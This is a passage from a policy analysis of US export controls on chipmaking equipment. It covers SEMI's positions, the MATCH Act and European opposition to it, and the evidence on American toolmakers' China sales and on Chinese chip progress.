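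These are mainly controls on listed machines, and SEMI had doubted that such controls would be enough. In April 2026, members of Congress were still asking allies to require licences for all supplies to advanced fabs and for servicing there. By then, the allies had accepted much of the American list, but not the broad control on fabs that SEMI thought essential.

In December 2024, BIS adopted a foreign product rule for chipmaking machines, a step equipment makers had worried about since 2022, but it exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands. In September 2025, it extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended the change for a year from 10 November 2025.

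### SEMI's positions after the October 2023 rule

SEMI responded with a short statement on the day BIS released the 2023 rules. SEMI (2023) accepted that a strong US chip sector was central to the administration's security aims, but pointed to "the risks of unilateral and broad controls". It promised to keep evaluating the rules and to tell the government how they affected the supply chain. The statement contains no proposals and does not repeat the call for allied restrictions on fabs and engineers that had caused controversy in February.

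BIS later extended the comment deadline to 17 January 2024, according to the Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The docket for the equipment rule lists 23 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). A web search turns up filings from SIA and the US-China Business Council but none from SEMI, though SEMI may still have filed one.

In its standing policy, on the undated page *Trade & Export Control*, SEMI repeats its case against unilateral controls but describes those harmed as "companies with operations in the United States". That wording includes the American subsidiaries of foreign companies, so it suits SEMI's international membership better than a defence of American companies alone would. SEMI also asks for a chance to comment before rules take effect, and criticises recent regulations for greatly expanding the range of items under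 US control.

Faster licensing has become a more prominent request. In December 2025 SEMI answered a Commerce Department inquiry about a programme to promote exports of American AI systems. According to SEMI's *Public Policy*, it recommended faster licensing, with checks based on the risk of a sale, and wanted the programme to be open to vetted foreign companies. SEMI's January 2026 policy strategy also sought faster licensing, along with alignment with allies and a narrower foreign product rule.

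From 3 to 5 March 2026, SEMI executives and more than 80 representatives of member companies lobbied in Washington. SEMI lists "narrowly tailored, coordinated export controls" among their priorities. Since 2023 SEMI has kept asking for coordination in general terms, while its detailed requests have been about the reach of US rules and the speed of licensing. A month after the Washington visit, members of Congress proposed to achieve coordination in a way that would greatly extend the reach of US rules.

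### The MATCH Act

Representative Michael Baumgartner and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), aims to make allied controls on chipmaking equipment match American ones. In the Senate, Pete Ricketts led a companion bill with Chuck Schumer and Jim Risch, according to Manufacturing Dive.

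The bill as introduced would require US agencies to begin talks with allied supplier countries at once and, within 60 days, to give Congress a list of the machines and Chinese facilities to be covered. By day 150, the agencies would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted a countrywide control on the listed machines and a licence requirement, with a policy of refusal, that would in practice ban supplying the listed facilities. The agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls.

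If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's exports. It could claim jurisdiction over the machines directly, restrict the American components inside them, or both. It would also require a US licence to service equipment at the listed facilities, and would refuse those licences.

The bill's definition of a relevant item includes foreign goods with any controlled American content, and goods containing chips presumably made with American technology or equipment. Modern chipmaking machines are full of electronics, so the definition would cover nearly all of them. The agencies could lift the controls once an ally complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own controls. The Act would expire after five years.

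Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* adds that the bill would ban exports of deep ultraviolet lithography machines to China and name five Chinese chip companies in law. BIS could not relax those provisions as easily as it revised its 2022 rule.

| | SEMI's proposals of January 2023 | MATCH Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| What allies should adopt | Controls on advanced fabs and on personnel | Controls on listed machines, supplies to listed facilities and servicing |
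| Deadline | None reported | 150 days, plus one extension of up to 90 |
| If allies hold back | More US licences for customers without military ties | US controls on the allies' own exports |

The bill's demands on allies are close to SEMI's first remedy. Both would put the Japanese company in the earlier example under the same restrictions as its American rival, and stop it from selling the etching machine or the valve, or sending the engineer. If Japan did not act, SEMI's fallback would have let the American company compete for the order, whereas the bill would stop the Japanese company from filling it.

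The bill would also make the presumption of approval that BIS introduced in 2023 apply less often. That presumption depends on a comparable foreign item being outside US rules, and few such items would remain if US jurisdiction covered nearly every foreign machine.

SEMI's stated principles support the MATCH Act's goal of aligning allies' export controls but conflict with its method, because SEMI wants a narrower foreign product rule and the bill would broaden the rule. Web searches turn up no public statement on the bill by SEMI, whose members' interests differ too much to infer support or opposition from the group's silence.

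### European opposition and the defence bill

The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act. On 26 November 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. His immediate aim was to get the act removed from the annual US defence bill, because its inclusion had made adoption much more likely.

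Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said European controls were effective, with "no leakage". That does not settle the American complaint, which is partly about sales and servicing that European law permits.

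The commercial stakes help explain the reaction. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls could cut the company's expected 2028 revenue by 10%, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same pressure. A senior European official said that when the EU raised the bill with the White House, it described the bill as Congress's initiative.

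In July, lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two other export-control measures to the defence bill, and Beijing protested (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). By then, negotiators had softened the servicing provision so that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China but would no longer face an outright ban.

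Even this softer version would give the US government a say over maintenance by Dutch and Japanese engineers, which SEMI had identified as a gap in January 2023. The measure was not yet law on 5 December, and 葉 reported that Congress expected a final vote on the defence bill before the holiday recess.

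## Did US equipment makers lose business, and did the controls slow China?

SEMI predicted that US toolmakers would lose billions of dollars in sales to foreign rivals while Chinese fabs went on making advanced chips. Soon after the rule came out, Lam Research had warned that it would lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023, and *Freeze-in-Place*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, had estimated that four US equipment makers would together lose $1.4 billion to $5.2 billion a year.

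Rhodium started from the $16.2 billion a year that Applied Materials, Lam, the inspection-machine maker KLA and the test-equipment maker Teradyne were earning in China. It assumed they would lose sales in proportion to the share of China's chip capacity that the rule affected. It counted fabs at 22 nanometres or less, because upgrading a 22-nanometre fab would require the non-planar transistors that trigger the control. Chinese-owned fabs in this range had 8.8% of the country's capacity, which gives the low estimate. Including foreign-owned fabs raises the share to 32%, which gives the high estimate. The low estimate better fits how the rule was applied, because BIS let four multinationals keep supplying their Chinese fabs.

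Advanced fabs spend more on equipment than their share of capacity suggests. Rhodium therefore made a second estimate from spending forecasts, using SEMI's own data, and got $2.8 billion for Chinese-owned fabs in 2023. Both methods assumed that US companies would otherwise have kept their market share, and neither counted machines those companies could sell to fabs elsewhere. Under the same forecasts, China's equipment spending would fall from $21.6 billion in 2022 to $15.4 billion in 2023, but it boomed instead.

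### Sales in China rose

The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party obtained data from the five largest toolmakers for its October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*. The toolmakers' combined sales in China reached $38 billion in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. McGuire (2025), who had helped develop export controls at the White House and State Department, gave Congress a breakdown by country in *Protecting the Foundation*. These sources, together with Rhodium's figures and Applied's accounts, allow a rough comparison.

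| Company | China revenue before the rule | China revenue in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $7.5 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Lam Research | $5.4 billion | About $6.3 billion |
| KLA | $2.7 billion | At least $3.6 billion |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron together | About $7 billion | More than $17 billion |

The companies' fiscal years differ, and Applied's earlier figure is for 2021. Lam's 2024 figure is calculated from percentages in the committee's report, and KLA's is the American total minus Applied's and Lam's shares. The earlier figure for ASML and Tokyo Electron combined is the total for all five companies minus the American total.

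Lam's sales in China fell at first. The committee's percentages imply that they were about $4.4 billion in fiscal 2023, which ended in June, roughly $1 billion less than the year before. That drop is about half the low end of the loss Lam had warned of, though the two aren't strictly comparable, because Lam was estimating the loss for the calendar year, relative to what it would otherwise have sold.

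A clearer decline came in fiscal 2025, when Applied Materials' China revenue fell 16%, to $8.5 billion, while its total revenue rose 4% (Applied Materials, 2025). Chief executive Gary Dickerson said on the earnings call that "multiple trade rule changes" had shrunk the market Applied could reach in China (MarketBeat, 2025). But China's share of ASML's revenue also fell, from 36% in 2024 to 24% in the first quarter of 2025, although ASML could sell to many customers that Applied could not. Trade rules therefore probably explain only part of Applied's decline.

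SEMI had also warned in 2020 that lower sales would mean less research. Applied's research spending rose 10% in the year its China revenue fell. It rose another 15% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to Applied Materials' *Form 8-K* (2026). Demand for AI chips helped to lift the company's full-year revenue by 21%, to a record $34.45 billion, according to Kwon's *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑* (2026). Applied might have spent still more on research with the missing Chinese sales, but it has not made the cut that SEMI feared.

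### A smaller share of a larger market

Companies can sell more and still lose market share. Suppose the Chinese market grows from 100 to 166, matching the 66% growth in the five toolmakers' sales, and US companies start with 40% of it. If they keep that share, their sales rise from 40 to 66. If their share falls by a fifth, to 32%, their sales rise only to 53. If it falls by 20 percentage points, to 20%, their sales drop to 33. They lose business in both of the last two cases, but their reported sales decline only in the last.

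SEMI's claim that some firms had lost 20% could mean that their share of sales fell by a fifth or by 20 percentage points. The table shows that the three American companies made about 68% of the five companies' China sales before the rule and 53% to 55% in 2024. Their share therefore fell by about a fifth, or roughly 14 percentage points, which is closer to the first reading. If it had fallen by 20 points, they would have sold about $18 billion in China in 2024, but they sold more than $20 billion.

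But this calculation is weak support for SEMI, because it covers three firms over about two years, while SEMI was describing some firms over a few months. It also leaves out Chinese toolmakers. Most importantly, ASML accounts for about two-thirds of the 2024 figure for the two foreign companies, and it mainly sells lithography machines, which the three American companies do not make. When a Chinese fab buys an extra lithography machine, the American share falls even if Lam and Applied have lost no orders.

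### Sales to restricted companies

The House committee also found that American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies on a US restricted list at the time fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. Over the same period, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to such companies more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. The committee concluded that US controls had created "an unlevel playing field", which is close to what SEMI had said.

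The American decline is about $1 billion a year, somewhat less than Rhodium's low estimate. If foreign companies took those orders, Tokyo Electron is the most likely to have won them, because it competes with Lam and Applied in etching and deposition machines.

These numbers are harder to interpret because the lists of restricted companies grew. The US added YMTC, China's largest maker of NAND memory, to the Entity List in December 2022. A Japanese company that sold YMTC the same amount every year would appear to have increased its sales to restricted companies after that date. If an American toolmaker stopped supplying YMTC once it was listed, the lost sales would not appear in the decline in American sales to restricted companies, because the earlier sales did not count as restricted.

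Some of the American business also moved to other Chinese customers. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on the lists fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all companies that were on the lists by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suspected that the newer customers were taking over the role of the restricted ones, though it did not accuse Lam of breaking the law. If the committee is right, Lam recovered its sales, so it lost less than SEMI predicted, and the controls were less effective because China still got the machines.

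### Two studies from one think tank

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published two studies with conflicting findings on the harm to US companies. In one, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen used company accounts to show that the three big American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the figures for 2024 are partly estimated. The same was broadly true of the leading Dutch and Japanese companies.

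Allen's main explanation is that Chinese fabs expected tighter controls and stockpiled equipment. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM International both said Chinese customers would probably soon buy less, because they were struggling to "digest" the equipment they already had. China was also building many fabs for older chips, which the rule mostly did not restrict. Allen also argued that when China cannot buy an advanced machine, somebody else usually does, because the world still needs the chips. ASML's finance chief told analysts that the company models global demand for wafers and is not concerned with which country makes them.

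William Reinsch, Jack Whitney and Matthew Schleich reached a different conclusion in CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (November 2024). They combined public data with interviews and found Chinese fabs replacing American machines in deposition, etching, inspection and testing. According to a brokerage analysis they cite, Chinese toolmakers won 47% of equipment tenders from Chinese foundries between January and August 2023. AMEC, whose machines helped SEMI win its case in 2015, expected its share of one type of etching equipment to reach 60%, up from 24% in October 2022. Press reports linked the rise to a sharp drop in Lam's sales.

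Evidence that Japanese or European companies took American orders is thinner. Several US toolmakers told Reinsch and colleagues that they had quickly lost share to such rivals. One source described a Japanese toolmaker that was removing American parts and advertising its products as free of US controls. Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose 82% year on year to $3.32 billion in the first quarter of 2024. But American sales were also booming. Asianet Newsable reports that China provided 45% of Applied's revenue in the quarter ending January 2024, its highest share. Japan's increase could therefore reflect stockpiling as easily as lost American orders. Reinsch and colleagues acknowledged that public data were too scarce to measure the shift. The companies they interviewed also had an interest in looser rules.

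Their best independent evidence is an April 2024 New York Federal Reserve study of US chip export controls. It found that revenue fell by 8.6% at affected American suppliers, while revenue and profits rose at foreign companies that sold to the targeted Chinese firms. American suppliers were also more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not target. The study covers export controls on chip technology in general, so the 8.6% figure is not an estimate for toolmakers or for the October 2022 rule.

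The two CSIS studies can both be right, because Allen mostly measures sales and Reinsch and colleagues mostly discuss share. Allen's study shows that the controls did not cause revenue to collapse, but it does not show how much American companies would have sold without them. It also identifies a harm that Rhodium's estimate left out, which is that American toolmakers kept their sales in China but supplied more of them from factories in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Their sales in China were 1.6 times the value of chipmaking equipment shipped there from the United States in 2021, and 3.1 times in 2024. Production shifted partly because some earlier controls applied only to goods shipped from the United States.

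### Goals older than the rule

Allen and the House committee both note that China wanted to replace foreign machines long before 2022. A 2015 roadmap for the "Made in China 2025" industrial plan called for Chinese companies to supply 30% of the equipment for 20-to-14-nanometre chipmaking by 2025. Naura, one of China's largest toolmakers, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. American companies would therefore have faced growing Chinese competition under any US policy.

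Fear of US controls still gave Chinese companies a reason to stop buying American technology. In 2019 more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers were working full time to remove it, according to a press report that Allen cites. No significant US export control applied to YMTC then, but the United States had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE the year before. This fits SEMI's account of the losses before October 2022, but it also means that withdrawing the October rule would not have won back all of those customers.

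Estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market vary widely. For 2023, Allen calculates that they supplied 9.6% by value of the equipment bought in China, while the House committee puts the figure at 14%. Reinsch and colleagues cite a "localization rate" of 40%, nearly double the previous year's. They define it as the share of tools produced domestically, so it may measure the number of machines rather than their value, counting a cheap cleaning machine the same as an expensive lithography machine. The lower figures are better for judging lost revenue. All three estimates suggest growth, and the committee's figure had more than doubled since 2020.

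### Advanced chips after the controls

SEMI also predicted that China could go on making advanced chips despite a unilateral control. This proved right in the narrow sense that in 2023 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was producing 7-nanometre chips for Huawei, which were much more advanced than the rule's 16/14-nanometre threshold.

The controls may still have slowed China down. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that China could not make chips more advanced than 7 nanometres at scale. He said its logic chipmakers had gone from two generations behind the leaders in 2019 to three by 2025. China's best AI chip had about 20% of the processing power of the best American one. McGuire projected from Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans that this share would fall to 4% by the end of 2027.

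Huawei was also expected to make far fewer AI chips than American companies, though estimates of its output differ. The US government thought Huawei would make no more than 200,000 in 2025. Another analysis put output of its main model at 800,000 that year, falling to about 300,000 in 2026 if China remained short of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The House committee compared these figures with the more than 14 million AI chips that American companies expected to produce and deploy in the United States in 2025. The higher estimate for Huawei is less than 6% of that.

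The October 2022 rule's share of this effect is harder to determine. Making chips much more advanced than 7 nanometres is very difficult without ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the Dutch government has kept out of China since 2019, at American urging. Much of the technical barrier that McGuire describes therefore comes from an allied control that predates the rule, which is consistent with SEMI's view that controls work when other suppliers take part. The 2022 rule probably did more to limit how many advanced chips China could make, by cutting SMIC and other advanced fabs off from American etching, deposition and inspection machines. The committee found that SMIC's advanced capacity had grown only a little since 2020, but it credited American, Dutch and Japanese controls together.

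### Machines and engineers from elsewhere

China's purchases from ASML show that a control on listed machines can stop sales of those machines without stopping sales of capable alternatives. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's newest immersion lithography machines in late 2023, Chinese orders for two of the restricted models fell to zero. Orders for an older model, still legal to sell to most Chinese fabs, nearly tripled. That model can also make 7-nanometre chips, though apparently less efficiently. In 2024 China bought 90 immersion machines, 70% of ASML's output by number, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. China has probably stockpiled some of them, so they may add to its advanced output for years.

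SEMI's prediction has held up best on servicing. According to McGuire, American companies stopped all maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs, on site and online, while engineers from allied companies kept working inside SMIC and Huawei plants. SMIC's most advanced fab, SMIC South, had lost access to all American technology but could still buy machines from allied countries, expand its capacity and improve its yields. McGuire thought China probably could not keep its deep ultraviolet machines running without ASML's help. If so, the engineers SEMI wanted allies to restrict were supporting the production the US rule was meant to stop.

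US licensing decisions also contributed to China's continued access to equipment, which SEMI blamed on foreign suppliers. SMIC had been on the Entity List since 2020, but under a lenient licensing policy. From January 2021 to December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates, of which BIS approved 110 and denied 22. The machines were probably for older chips, but many machines can make both older and newer ones.

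### What Chinese toolmakers can build

Chinese machines have been a weaker substitute than SEMI implied. McGuire estimated that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. The 2015 roadmap called for China to make its own immersion lithography machine by 2025. In October 2025 the House committee wrote that China had not yet produced a commercially viable one, although SMIC was reportedly testing a prototype from an affiliate of the state-owned toolmaker SiCarrier.

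The controls gave Chinese fabs a reason to buy Chinese tools, but they also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expertise. Allen found that research spending at eight listed Chinese equipment companies grew very quickly both before and after the controls, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. The slowdown could be due to the loss of foreign help, or to stockpiling, since fabs that had stockpiled foreign machines would need fewer Chinese ones. Allen's data exclude Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, so the true growth may be faster.

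Suppliers in allied countries have partly made up for the loss of American parts. Chinese toolmakers can still buy most components from Japan, which is one of the two largest suppliers, along with the United States. McGuire noted that many machines are designed to take competing parts from several vendors.
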